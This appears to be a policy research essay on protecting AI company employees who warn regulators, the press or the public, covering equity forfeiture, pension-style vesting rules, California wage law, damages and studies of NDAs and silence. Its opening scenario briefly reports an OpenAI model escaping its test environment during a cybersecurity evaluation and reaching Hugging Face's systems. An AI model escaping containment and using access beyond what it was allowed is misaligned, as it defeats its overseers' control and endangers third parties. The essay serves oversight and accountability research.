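Gitau and colleagues write that letting employees make a disclosure directly to the public is unprecedented in the United States. That is broadly true of private companies but not of the federal government. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act protected Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. S. 1792 adopts that act's test for what a person may report, including the phrase "substantial and specific danger", but does not protect people who tell the press.

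### Three people who speak

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand. One such employee might warn a regulator, and another might give the same warning to a journalist. A third might use only public information to write that the company is releasing products too quickly to please investors.

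| Law or proposal | Warns a regulator | Tells a journalist | Criticises the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Only the SEC, about securities violations | No | No |
| S. 1792 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company responded inadequately | No | No |
| SB 53 | Only safety staff, about catastrophic risks or breaches of the act | No | No |
| S. 1792 with the AIWI and CARMA proposals | Yes | If official channels fail or the danger is imminent | No |
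| EU directive | Yes, about breaches of listed EU laws | On similar conditions | No |
| British law | Yes, if the regulator is on the official list for that subject | On stricter conditions | No |

The defence-bill amendment should produce the same results as S. 1792 if its wording is as close as Sayidali and colleagues suggest. S. 1792 would protect the employee who warned a regulator much better than SB 53 would. Even she might not be protected under SB 53, because a break-in at another company's systems might not threaten 50 people or $1 billion in property.

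None of the laws in the table protects the strategy critic, although a non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's affects her most. They all protect information about wrongdoing or danger, and she has only an opinion about her former employer.

Under Connecticut's section 31-51q, private employers can be liable if they discipline or dismiss an employee for exercising constitutional rights of free speech, as long as the speech does not substantially interfere with her work or her working relationship with the employer. Courts have limited this protection to speech on matters of public concern, which could include an AI company's strategy. But the law addresses discipline and dismissal, so it might not help a former employee who is excluded from a share sale.

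Outside testers also lack protection, because S. 1792 covers only people the company pays for their work, and testers often examine models unpaid. They have no shares to lose, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the company can cut off their access to the model.

### The case against broader bans

The most serious objection is that these laws could expose secrets. Bullock and Arnold support S. 1792, but they warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors with impunity. A regulator can examine a warning privately and discard it if it is wrong, but a newspaper cannot take back a description of a model's weaknesses once criminals have read it. This is a good reason to limit public disclosure of confidential information, as the conditions in European law try to do, but not a good reason to allow a ban on criticism based on public facts,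 since such criticism reveals no secrets.

Another objection, based on freedom of contract, is that some employees want to sell their silence. A person with a harassment claim may prefer a large private settlement to a public trial, and the company will pay less if it cannot buy privacy. Employees may also want mutual non-disparagement agreements. A law that banned every payment for silence would take these choices away from people it was meant to help.

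The argument is much weaker for vested equity, because the company offers nothing new in return for silence. Delaware courts might still uphold a condition of silence if the grant stated it explicitly, as they upheld Cantor Fitzgerald's condition against competing. That possibility is a reason to settle the point by statute.

Companies also worry about accidental violations. Under a rule like 21F-17, a careless sentence in an old template can lead to a penalty even if no manager meant to silence anyone. A large developer can afford the review that Debevoise recommends, but a start-up with ten employees may have copied its exit agreement from the internet. A legislature could give companies 60 days to correct a first mistake, provided they had not used the agreement to threaten anyone and they notified everyone who had signed it.

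These objections suggest a narrower law, one that forbids the bargain instead of listing the reports it protects. California already has part of one. Under section 12964.5 of its Government Code, an employer may not offer a raise or bonus in exchange for a non-disparagement agreement that would stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Similar limits apply to separation agreements. The employee may tell anyone, including a journalist, but the law does not help her if the conduct was dangerous and legal. A version for equity could read:

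> No company or affiliate may cancel or repurchase vested equity, or restrict its transfer or sale, because the holder has criticised the company or refused to promise not to. This section does not permit anyone to disclose trade secrets.

All three speakers could keep their shares under this rule. The company could still sue the second speaker for breach of confidence if she gave the journalist secret test results, and it could still offer new money for a promise of silence. The rule would only prevent it from making pay that people had already earned depend on their silence.

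A company could try to get around a law protecting earned equity by rewriting its grants so that shares vest two years after an employee leaves, and only if she has not criticised the company in the meantime. To prevent this, the law would have to treat equity as vested once the holder has completed the required period of work, even if the grant agreement says otherwise.

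## Laws that protect pay already earned

Under a law that forbids companies to punish critics through their shares, the critic still has to show why the company acted. A legislature could avoid that problem by protecting pay instead of speech, so that once someone had earned the pay, no later condition could take it away, whatever the company's reason. The United States has applied such a rule to pensions since the 1970s.

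### How pensions became nonforfeitable

Before 1974, many American pension plans had "bad boy" clauses. A worker could lose a pension after decades of service for dishonesty, repeated absence, insubordination or taking a job with a competitor. Congress ended most of these clauses with the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). Section 203 of the act (*Minimum vesting standards* in the U.S. Code) makes the normal retirement benefit "nonforfeitable" at retirement age. It also limits how long benefits can take to vest. In an individual account plan, the employer's contributions must vest fully after three years of service, or in steps between the second year and the sixth.

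In *Winer v. Edison Brothers Stores Pension Plan* (1979), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that a pension plan had to pay two employees whom the company had dismissed in May 1976 for taking kickbacks from suppliers. Henry Winer had worked there for 33 years and Joseph Fingerhut for 38, and Fingerhut admitted receiving payments every year for twenty years. The plan disqualified anyone who had been dishonest in the company's business, so its retirement committee had refused to pay either man. The judges cited a House committee report explaining that employees keep a vested benefit even if they join a competitor or their employer otherwise considers them "disloyal".

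The committee argued that the plan let it decide who qualified, and that judges should accept any rational decision it made in good faith. The Eighth Circuit said this authority did not include deciding what the statute allowed. If a similar statute covered equity, a clause giving a company sole discretion would protect it no better.

In *Vink v. SHV North America Holding Corp* (1982), a federal judge in New York held that Nicholas Vink had a right to his pension even though he had pleaded guilty to mail fraud and to lying on a loan application, and had received a 14-month prison sentence. Vink had run a subsidiary of SHV, which alleged that he had also diverted more than $3 million of its business to his own companies. SHV wanted an exception for fraud, but the judge said that only Congress could create one. If courts did so, the judge reasoned, companies would start withholding pensions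 from "allegedly disloyal employees" and judges would have to decide which misdeeds counted.

That reasoning is the best argument for applying the same rule to equity. If no misconduct can justify cancelling shares, a company gains nothing by describing criticism as a leak or a breach of policy. It can still sue over a real wrong, as Edison sued both men for damages and SHV sued Vink for the kickbacks and diverted profits.

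### What employers can still take

The exceptions in section 203 are narrow. For example, a plan may suspend payments while a retiree works for the same employer again. Employers have the most freedom over benefits that vest sooner than the law requires. A Treasury regulation reproduced by FindLaw gives the example of a plan that vests benefits after three years under rules that would have let the employer wait five. The employer may take those benefits from someone who joins a competitor after four years of service, but not from someone who has completed five. National Underwriter notes that several federal appeals courts have made the same distinction.

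The regulation also defines a nonforfeitable right as an unconditional one. A right does not qualify if it depends on "subsequent forbearance", which means the holder refraining from something later. Staying silent is a forbearance, so an ordinary pension plan cannot require a former employee's silence as a condition of a benefit that must vest by law. The law firm Faegre Drinker applies the rule to whistleblowers in *Retirement Benefits Which Way Does the Whistle Blow* and concludes that an employer must pay their vested benefits no matter how badly it thinks they behaved. The firm doubts that a court would enforce a plan that listed whistleblowing as misconduct, although it knew of no decision on the point.

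ERISA does not protect ordinary share grants. It covers plans that provide retirement income or postpone pay until employees leave their jobs or later, but employees usually earn shares, and can sometimes sell them, while they still work for the company.

Highly paid staff can lose the protection even for their pensions, because ERISA exempts "top-hat" plans, which are unfunded promises of deferred pay to a select group of managers or highly paid employees. CFO reported that a federal court in Pennsylvania let the car-parts retailer Pep Boys end the supplemental pension of James Bryan, a former executive, because he had competed with it. Bryan said nobody had told him about the forfeiture clause when he was hired. Joseph Foley, an energy trader at American Electric Power, also lost his benefits. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Trader Forfeits Plan Benefits by Misconduct*, the judge applied ordinary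 contract principles and held that the benefits could be forfeited even though the plan did not mention forfeiture.

A law covering equity should leave out the exemption. It is usually justified on the grounds that senior people can negotiate their own terms, but AI researchers, who may earn as much as executives, generally receive the company's standard grant agreement.

### The same rule for vested equity

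A statute could read:

> Equity vests when the holder completes the work for which the company granted it, within four years. Once it has vested, no one may cancel it, reduce it or buy it back without the holder's consent, even if the equity plan allows it.

The first sentence prevents a company from making shares vest only after several years of silence. The second blocks cancellation and forced repurchase. Under this rule, Daniel Kokotajlo would have kept his units without having to show that his refusal to sign was a protected act or provide evidence of the company's motive. The same would be true for someone who criticised the company's strategy.

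The statute would need an exception for restricted stock units that turn into shares only if the employee completes the required service and the company is then listed or sold. Many private companies issue these units, and the second condition spares employees a tax bill on shares they cannot sell. The exception could allow conditions that depend on a listing or sale of the whole company, but not conditions about an individual's conduct.

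The rule should also protect workers less than ERISA does in one respect. Pension law generally stops an employer from collecting a debt out of a worker's pension, because the worker and any dependants need it in old age. A company that has won a judgment against an engineer for stealing a model should be able to collect from her shares, as any other creditor could. The law would also need an exception for the rules that require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses after correcting false accounts.

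Because the rule applies whatever the company's reasons, it would override the Delaware decisions that let companies cancel equity when people join competitors. Companies value that power and would probably fight this law harder than one limited to speech. A legislature has to choose between a simple rule with more opponents and a narrower one that requires employees to prove why the company acted.

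The rule's other weakness is that the two sentences above stop a company from cancelling a worker's shares but not from excluding the worker from share sales. A pension pays cash from a known date, so a worker who cannot lose the right to it will normally receive the money. A private company's shares may bring in nothing until somebody buys them, so a worker who is excluded from sales may keep the shares and still receive no money.

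A similar problem has come up in pension law. Thomas Heinz, a retired construction worker, took a job as a supervisor, which his pension plan allowed. The plan then changed its rules to forbid that work and suspended his payments. In *Central Laborers' Pension Fund v. Heinz* (2004), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a new restriction on receiving a benefit reduces the benefit, even if the monthly amount stays the same. The Court was applying a separate part of ERISA that forbids plans to cut benefits already earned. The reasoning fits shares well, since much of their value comes from the right to sell them, but it applies only to restrictions added later, so a company that reserved control over sales from the beginning could argue that it had reduced nothing.

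The statute therefore needs to cover sales expressly:

> Every holder of vested equity may take part on the same terms in any sale the company arranges or pays for. The company may refuse a private transfer only because of who the buyer is or because the transfer would break the law.

### A release in exchange for wages

California's wage law may offer more immediate protection because it is already in force. Section 206.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers from requiring a release of claims to wages due unless they have paid those wages. A release required in violation of the section is void, and requiring one is a misdemeanor. Some employers gain leverage by tying a departing employee's bonus or deferred pay to a release, but Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that this can backfire. If vested units count as wages due, OpenAI's old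 practice of requiring employees to sign a general release to keep them looks much like what the section forbids.

Section 206.5 does not directly cover a promise of silence, because refraining from criticism is different from giving up a wage claim. Section 206 is more useful because it requires an employer in a wage dispute to pay the part it admits owing "without condition", and a demand for silence is a condition.

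An important defence for employers is that courts uphold a release if the two sides honestly disagreed about whether the employer owed the wages. Weintraub's *Can An Employee Release A Wage Claim?* (2009) explains this exception, and Seyfarth cites two appeal decisions that applied it. A company could argue that legal doubt about whether equity counts as wages amounts to an honest disagreement, which would help make the release valid if a court accepted the argument.

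### Whether vested shares are wages

The Labor Code defines wages as "all amounts for labor performed", however the parties calculate them. Two California cases have considered whether equity fits.

David Schachter, a stockbroker at what is now part of Citigroup, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company stock at a 25% discount. He received 82 shares in two batches, each due to vest after two years. He resigned in March 1996, before either vested, and lost both the shares and the pay he had given up for them. He sued to recover the pay.

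In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the California Supreme Court agreed that restricted stock was a form of wages, which Citigroup had not disputed. But it held that employees earn incentive pay only when they meet the plan's conditions, and Schachter lost because he had not stayed for the required two years.

This reasoning helps people whose shares have vested, because they have met the condition. Section 221 of the Labor Code forbids employers from taking back wages they have paid, and section 219 prevents the parties from agreeing otherwise. Cancelling vested shares would then resemble taking back last year's salary, as OpenAI's employees had assumed.

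A company could reply that the plan decides when incentive pay is earned, and then write a plan under which people earn their shares only by staying silent after they leave. The employee's best answer comes from the court's discussion of vacation pay in Schachter's case. In *Suastez v. Plastic Dress-Up Co.* (1982), the same court had held that workers earn vacation pay day by day, so an employer could not require them to still be employed at the end of the year to receive it. Schachter argued that his shares should work the same way. The Supreme Court of California disagreed because incentive pay encourages people to provide "efficient and faithful service", whereas vacation pay rewards work already done. An employee could argue that this reasoning does not support a condition of silence after employment ends, which encourages no further work. The argument is strong, but Schachter's case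 did not involve such a condition.

Gautam Shah joined the mobile gaming company Skillz in 2015. In January 2018, days after he asked for a promotion and more money, the company searched his email and found that he had forwarded a confidential report to his personal account. It dismissed him for cause the same day, on the recommendation of a committee that never spoke to him, and he lost 60,086 vested stock options under the equity plan. A jury later found that Skillz had broken its contracts with him.

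In *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that options are not wages. It reasoned that they are rights to buy shares, not "amounts", and that their eventual value is unknowable when the company grants them. The court distinguished restricted stock, which has "an ascertainable value" and is received at once. It also treated the statement in *Schachter* that restricted stock is wages as unnecessary to that decision. Shah could recover for breach of contract, but not the punitive damages or legal fees he sought through claims based on wage law.

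| Type of equity | Likely position in California |
|---|---|
| Vested options that the holder has not exercised | Not wages |
| Vested restricted shares | Probably wages, and earned |
| Units that have turned into shares | Probably the same, but neither case involved them |
| Units with a claim on a private company's future profits | Unclear |
| Unvested equity | Not yet earned |

The fourth row describes what OpenAI's staff held in 2024. The company could argue that the amount was not ascertainable, because employees had told the tax authority their units were worth $0 when granted. The employees could cite the price in the latest tender offer. Options raise a different problem, because an employee may have to spend her own money to turn them into shares. The company could then say that she bought the shares as an investor.

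Sanford Heisler (2021), a law firm that represents employees, wrote before the Skillz decision that California wages specifically include stock awards, a statement that now needs an exception for options. The firm also cited decisions applying the wage rules to highly paid executives, so a high salary would not disqualify a researcher from this protection, though it might disqualify her from ERISA's.

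Even if a critic won outright on this question, she would still have unsold shares. Once a company has issued the shares, it has paid the wage, and the Labor Code does not require the company to find a buyer or let her take part in a tender offer.

### Equity in double back pay

If a company breaks one of these laws, the employee needs a remedy that covers every kind of pay she lost, including equity. S. 1792 would give an employee who suffered retaliation twice her back pay with interest, plus reinstatement and compensation for other losses. The bill doesn't mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether back pay includes it.

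In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the pay that a court doubles. They thought the bill would probably let people recover vested equity they had lost, but that the law on unvested equity was unsettled. They saw *Skillz* as another reason for doubt. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, were slightly more optimistic about existing case law but also wanted the statute to mention equity.

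An award could double if the law's wording counts equity as pay. Engineers at Anthropic, for example, reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% was equity.

Illustration. Suppose half of that pay is equity and an engineer loses two years' pay because she reported a danger. If the court counts only cash, double back pay comes to

2 × 2 × $278,500 = $1,114,000.

If it also counts equity, she receives

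2 × 2 × $557,000 = $2,228,000.

Neither sum includes the value of vested shares that the company has stopped her from selling. Back pay replaces what she would have earned if she had kept her job, and she had already earned those shares. Someone who resigned, found another job and then criticised her old employer may have lost no pay, so doubling her back pay would give her nothing if the company excluded her from a tender offer. She would have to claim that loss as ordinary damages, which the bill does not double.

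Gitau and colleagues argue that a larger award would also deter companies, since $600,000 means little to one that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But the larger award, $2.2 million, is still less than 0.04% of that spending. Including equity would reassure the employee more than it would deter the company, and a fine tied to revenue is a better deterrent. Gitau and colleagues also suggest making unvested equity vest early as compensation, which would give people a positive reason to report. Early vesting would suit someone whose working relationships make reinstatement unrealistic.

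A sentence covering vested shares could read:

> The court shall award twice any loss that the holder suffers because the company cancelled her vested equity, bought it back or prevented its sale.

### Putting a price on private shares

A court needs a share price and a date to calculate that loss, but a private company's shares may have no reliable market price. Skillz argued that the court should value Shah's options as of about the time of his dismissal, almost three years before the company went public. The jury awarded more than $11.5 million, based on prices after the listing. The trial judge cut this to about $4.4 million, and the California Court of Appeal raised it to $6,694,000, using the average share price after the lock-up ended.

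The appeal judges reasoned that contract law normally measures damages at the date of the breach because the injured person can buy replacement shares, which Shah could not do while Skillz was private. They also warned that valuing the options at the earlier date would let private start-ups take them from dismissed employees "with relative impunity". The company had to bear the uncertainty its breach had caused, but Shah still needed evidence that he would have kept his shares until the listing. The founders had not sold theirs, which helped his case.

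A tender offer makes part of this easier because it sets a price and a date. The difficulty is that an excluded holder still owns her shares.

Illustration (invented figures). A company unlawfully stops a former employee from selling 10,000 shares at $200. Two years later she wins in court and can sell them. If the price has fallen to $120, she has lost

10,000 × ($200 − $120) = $800,000.

If the price has risen to $300, her shares are worth $1 million more than she would have received in the sale, so she has no loss to claim.

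Delaware's method gives much the same answer. In *Duncan v. TheraTx* (2001), the state's Supreme Court compared the highest price soon after a wrongful ban on sales began with the average price soon after it ended. When a company's value keeps rising, as OpenAI's did between 2024 and mid-2026, excluding a critic may therefore cost it nothing in damages. The critic has meanwhile spent two years with most of her savings at the company's mercy, and doubling her loss does not help because there is no loss to double. A statute could set a minimum award, such as 10% of the value of the blocked shares. In the example she would receive at least

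0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000,

whatever happened to the price.

### Orders before the sale closes

Schachter sued in May 1998 and lost in November 2009, and Shah won his final award more than six years after his dismissal. A tender offer ordinarily stays open for only 20 business days, so a court that wants to do more than award damages has to act before it has decided the case.

Judges can already issue temporary orders, but they usually refuse if money could repair the harm later, and a missed share sale looks like a loss of money. Gitau and colleagues would make these orders easier to get in retaliation cases by copying section 98.7 of the California Labor Code, which lets the state's Labor Commissioner ask a court for a temporary order after finding reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking the law. Their proposal is meant to let people keep their jobs during a case. Former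 employees have no job to keep, so the statute would also have to mention share sales.

If only an agency can ask for the order, it might need most of the 20 days just to assign an investigator. Ganz and Koch would let the whistleblower ask a court for the order herself, on the same standard, and would not let the company suspend it by appealing. California's general whistleblower law already works roughly this way. This approach suits a tender offer much better, as long as the company must tell holders early that it is excluding them.

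The order could work like the final clause of the non-forfeiture covenant, with the court holding the sale proceeds until the case ended. A mistake in the holder's favour would then do little damage, while one in the company's favour could leave her without another buyer for years. The court would therefore be justified in acting on reasonable cause instead of waiting for proof.

Courts often require a person who obtains an early order to deposit money in case the order turns out to be wrong. Someone whose wealth is in shares she cannot sell may be unable to raise the money. The statute should let the proceeds held by the court serve as the deposit.

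## Whether separating equity from speech makes people speak

All of these designs assume that people at AI companies would say more if they could not lose their shares for speaking. The evidence for this is indirect. Most of it comes from research on accounting fraud, employer reviews and non-compete clauses, with a small amount of testimony from AI company staff.

### Stock options and silence about fraud

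Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied US companies whose shareholders had sued them over false accounts. Posner (2016) gives the details: 784 lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. While the misreporting lasted, these companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in a control group. Among the misreporting companies, staff had fewer options at those where an employee blew the whistle:

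| Share of the company covered by staff options | An employee blew the whistle | No employee did |
|---|---|---|
| Granted during the misreporting | 1.37% | 2.44% |
| Held by staff | 3.47% | 6.14% |

The researchers' explanation is that staff with options lose money when the truth comes out. Options magnify the loss.

In a hypothetical example, a share trades at $200 and an employee has an option to buy it for $150, so using the option now would gain her $50. If news of a fraud pushes the price down to $180, her gain shrinks to $30, a 40% loss, while a shareholder loses 10%.

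Owning shares gives employees a reason to stay quiet even if no contract forbids criticism. An AI researcher with $2 million in vested shares loses $100,000 if her warning lowers the share price by 5%. That equals her expected loss from a 5% chance that the company cancels all her shares. A non-forfeiture covenant would remove the risk of cancellation but not the loss from a lower price. Most criticism moves a share price by much less than 5%, so the threat of cancellation is probably the larger deterrent for an ordinary critic. Owning shares is a stronger deterrent for someone whose evidence could stop a product launch, because a more serious warning lowers the price more.

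Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Call and colleagues had conceded that they could not observe why anyone stayed silent. Companies that grant many options may differ in other ways, such as being younger and having staff who trust the founders. Giving options to everyone is also an expensive way to silence the few people who know about a fraud. The SEC's programme of large rewards for whistleblowers began only in August 2011, so most employees in the sample had no such reward to weigh against their options.

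In an experiment with 211 participants, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson varied whether people's hypothetical stock options were close to vesting and whether they were worth anything. Their paper, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, is a draft still under revision. When vesting was close, participants were more willing to report a fraud if their options were valuable, but when it was far off, they were more willing if the options were worthless. One possible reason is that people with something to lose want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. An AI engineer who expects to hold her shares for ten years might report a dangerous model for the same reason. However, the experiment measured only what participants said they would do, and reporting a real fraud is much harder.

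The fraud findings probably overstate how much ownership discourages warnings about AI safety. Exposing a fraud tends to lower the share price because the fraud has usually inflated it, but a safety warning may not lower the price. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between early 2024 and the summer of 2026, while former employees were criticising it in public. However, staff at private companies often have more of their wealth in their employer's shares than employees elsewhere, and they can't easily sell.

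### When states narrowed nondisclosure agreements

In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) looked for the effect in about 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously.

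A simple comparison of reviews before and after would have been misleading, because the same states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time. The researchers therefore used differences between industries. NDAs cover about 41% of workers in construction but 70% in professional and technical services. In the three states, the researchers measured how much more ratings fell in industries with many NDAs than in industries with few. They then subtracted the same difference in states that had not changed their law. They estimated that ratings would fall by 0.27 stars in an industry where every worker had an NDA. At the average coverage of about 60%, that is

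0.27 × 0.6 = 0.16 stars,

or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48.

The fall was about 6% in the journal version, as summarised in the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs but no more on the advantages, which suggests that the laws mainly freed people to criticise. In the earlier version, reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title. As much as 20% to 30% of the effects came from news coverage of NDAs, so a new right may have little effect on people who never hear of it.

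Two other studies used similar changes in state law. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found a significant increase in workplace safety inspections that began with a whistleblower. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that the press published more about the affected companies, in a more negative tone, and that share prices reacted more strongly to the articles. A law that frees employees to talk to reporters may therefore also increase the money that employees with shares lose by talking.

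The inspections are the closest parallel to AI safety, since they involve a physical danger and a report to a regulator. Glassdoor reviews are a weaker parallel because they are anonymous, they mostly concern working conditions, and few reviewers can have had millions of dollars at stake. Someone who puts her name to a warning about an AI model takes risks that a narrower NDA does not remove. It is reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction at AI companies, but the 6% figure can't be used to estimate its size.

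### Clauses that work without a court

People often obey contract terms that no court would enforce. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used survey data on 11,500 people in the US labour force and found that workers with non-competes moved to competitors less often, even in states that do not enforce such clauses. These workers frequently gave the clause as an important reason for turning down an offer, and did so more often if they thought a lawsuit was likely. Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable non-competes are valid.

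*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports a field experiment with two competing finance firms and about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Every contract contained an NDA, and some, chosen at random, also contained a non-compete. Half of those who opened a contract with the non-compete in its usual place, on page seven, spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The non-compete had no detectable effect on who went to work for the competitor until the first firm sent departing workers a reminder of their obligations. After that, it kept many of them away, including in states where it was void. When the firm later released some workers early, they became 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's job than those not yet released.

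OpenAI also gave people its exit papers as they were leaving, when it told them what they owed the company. The experiment therefore suggests that a law voiding silence clauses would change more if it also made companies write to everyone who had signed one. Workers without a non-compete passed on no more confidential material than workers with one, and the researchers could rule out even small increases. This offers some support for relying on confidentiality agreements alone to protect companies' secrets, although recruiters hired for an hour's work know much less than an AI researcher does.

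### OpenAI's former staff after May 2024

Few of OpenAI's former staff spoke publicly at first after the company released them from the exit agreement, so fear of losing their shares may not have been the main reason for their silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, and only five had publicly reported being released. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who had broken the story, replied there that OpenAI had released people widely and that the overwhelming majority had made no immediate public comment.

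Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had also been released, gave several reasons. Some people were still unsure of their legal position or were still deciding what to say. Most did not want to be associated with a controversy, and most were not inclined to disparage a former employer. A person can also criticise a company without mentioning an old contract, so the count of five is a poor measure of how many people spoke.

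A few former employees did speak soon afterwards. Hilton still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. Of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed, five gave their names and two stayed anonymous, even though OpenAI had by then promised not to cancel anyone's vested units. One of the five, William Saunders, testified to the US Senate that September, according to AIWI.

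Public criticism was easier to find by 2026. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported in February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described further resignations over safety. WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that former OpenAI employee David Robinson published an essay in October calling for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry. Current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns on AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

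The releases may have contributed, but in those two years the models also became far more capable, and OpenAI let people sell much more of their stock. Anthropic says it never tied vested equity to silence, yet its researchers were resigning in public at the same time as OpenAI's, so a change in OpenAI's contracts cannot explain the whole trend.

A better test would compare former OpenAI employees who had equity under threat with those who did not. According to one commenter on the *Canaries* post, the threat applied only to people who left from 2019 onwards, and he had signed an exit agreement without having any equity. Researchers could count how often people in each group criticised OpenAI before and after May 2024. If those with equity under threat became much more outspoken and the others did not, the threat had probably been keeping them quiet. With so few public critics, however, the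 difference might be too small to distinguish from chance.

### What else keeps people quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" is a broad label, and staying silent in a meeting is different from staying silent in public. But protecting shares would not remove the fear of looking foolish or difficult in front of colleagues.

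*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey of AI company staff but gives no numbers. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. Another had not known that any government channel existed and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who felt uncomfortable even asking how the internal procedure worked. It also repeats the remark about subtle consequences, so the two documents are not independent evidence. A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University, which have been asking staff at six leading developers about barriers to speaking up, may provide more evidence. AIWI plans to publish a report.

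Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and became head of research at the AI evaluator METR, wrote in the *Canaries* discussion that financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had signed the exit agreement, and she cared about being known for keeping her word so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Besides confidentiality agreements, she thought the main obstacles to criticism were the companies' informal power and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. A company can lose interest in working with a critic or make life harder for her friends who still work there, and none of the clauses or statutes about equity would prevent that.

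Current employees can also lose their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denied the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who suspect retaliation may keep quiet either way. Dismissal is worse for engineers on H-1B work visas, who generally have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the United States.

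Employees who speak out may also face a long and expensive legal fight. Wilson and colleagues recount that the US Labor Department's safety agency spent nearly four years on the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and that three more years passed before lawyers took his testimony. The "Right to Warn" signatories had a volunteer lawyer, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. A volunteer can spare employees the legal fees, but the case may still take years.

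People's careers vary after they speak out. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, now work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who signed while at Google DeepMind, still leads a research team there. But signing a letter with twelve others is safer than accusing one company alone. AIWI reviewed the cases of six named whistleblowers at technology companies and found that the company changed something in all six, although at least one of the whistleblowers was still unemployed. People whose complaints achieved nothing are less likely to become known, so these cases probably make whistleblowing look more effective than it is.

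### Selling early or giving shares away

Only getting rid of the shares removes the incentive that comes from owning them. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid any real or apparent conflict with her work at METR. She would have done so sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell.

Selling early can be very expensive. Someone who sold OpenAI shares in early 2024 missed most of the tenfold rise that followed and would have owed tax on the sale. Few people will give up that much to end a conflict of interest, and those who most expect the company to succeed will be the least willing.

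In the experiment by Scheetz and colleagues, half of the participants who held stock options said that, on discovering a fraud, they would sell their stock if they could. That would usually be insider trading, so an employee who wants to be free to speak needs to set up a trading plan before she learns anything alarming.

The right to sell also isn't enough if people don't use it. Scheetz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which people with unrestricted stock were less willing to report wrongdoing than people with restricted stock. Someone who can sell today has more reason to worry about today's price. A put right or an open market would protect a critic from the company, but she would still lose money if her criticism lowered the price before she sold.

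Giving shares to charity avoids personal gain, but the donor may still want the price to stay high for the charity's sake. OpenAI would not let Barnes donate her equity, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it. For someone with $2 million in shares and the same pledge, a 5% fall in the price would cost her $20,000 and her charities $80,000. If she cares about the charities' work, she has reason to avoid both losses. An immediate gift works better if the charity sells the shares at once.

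A company could also pay employees more in cash and less in stock. OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee, so replacing half of it with cash would cost $750,000 per person each year, which the company would rather spend on computing. Many employees would refuse the cash, since they joined partly for the chance that their shares would multiply in value.
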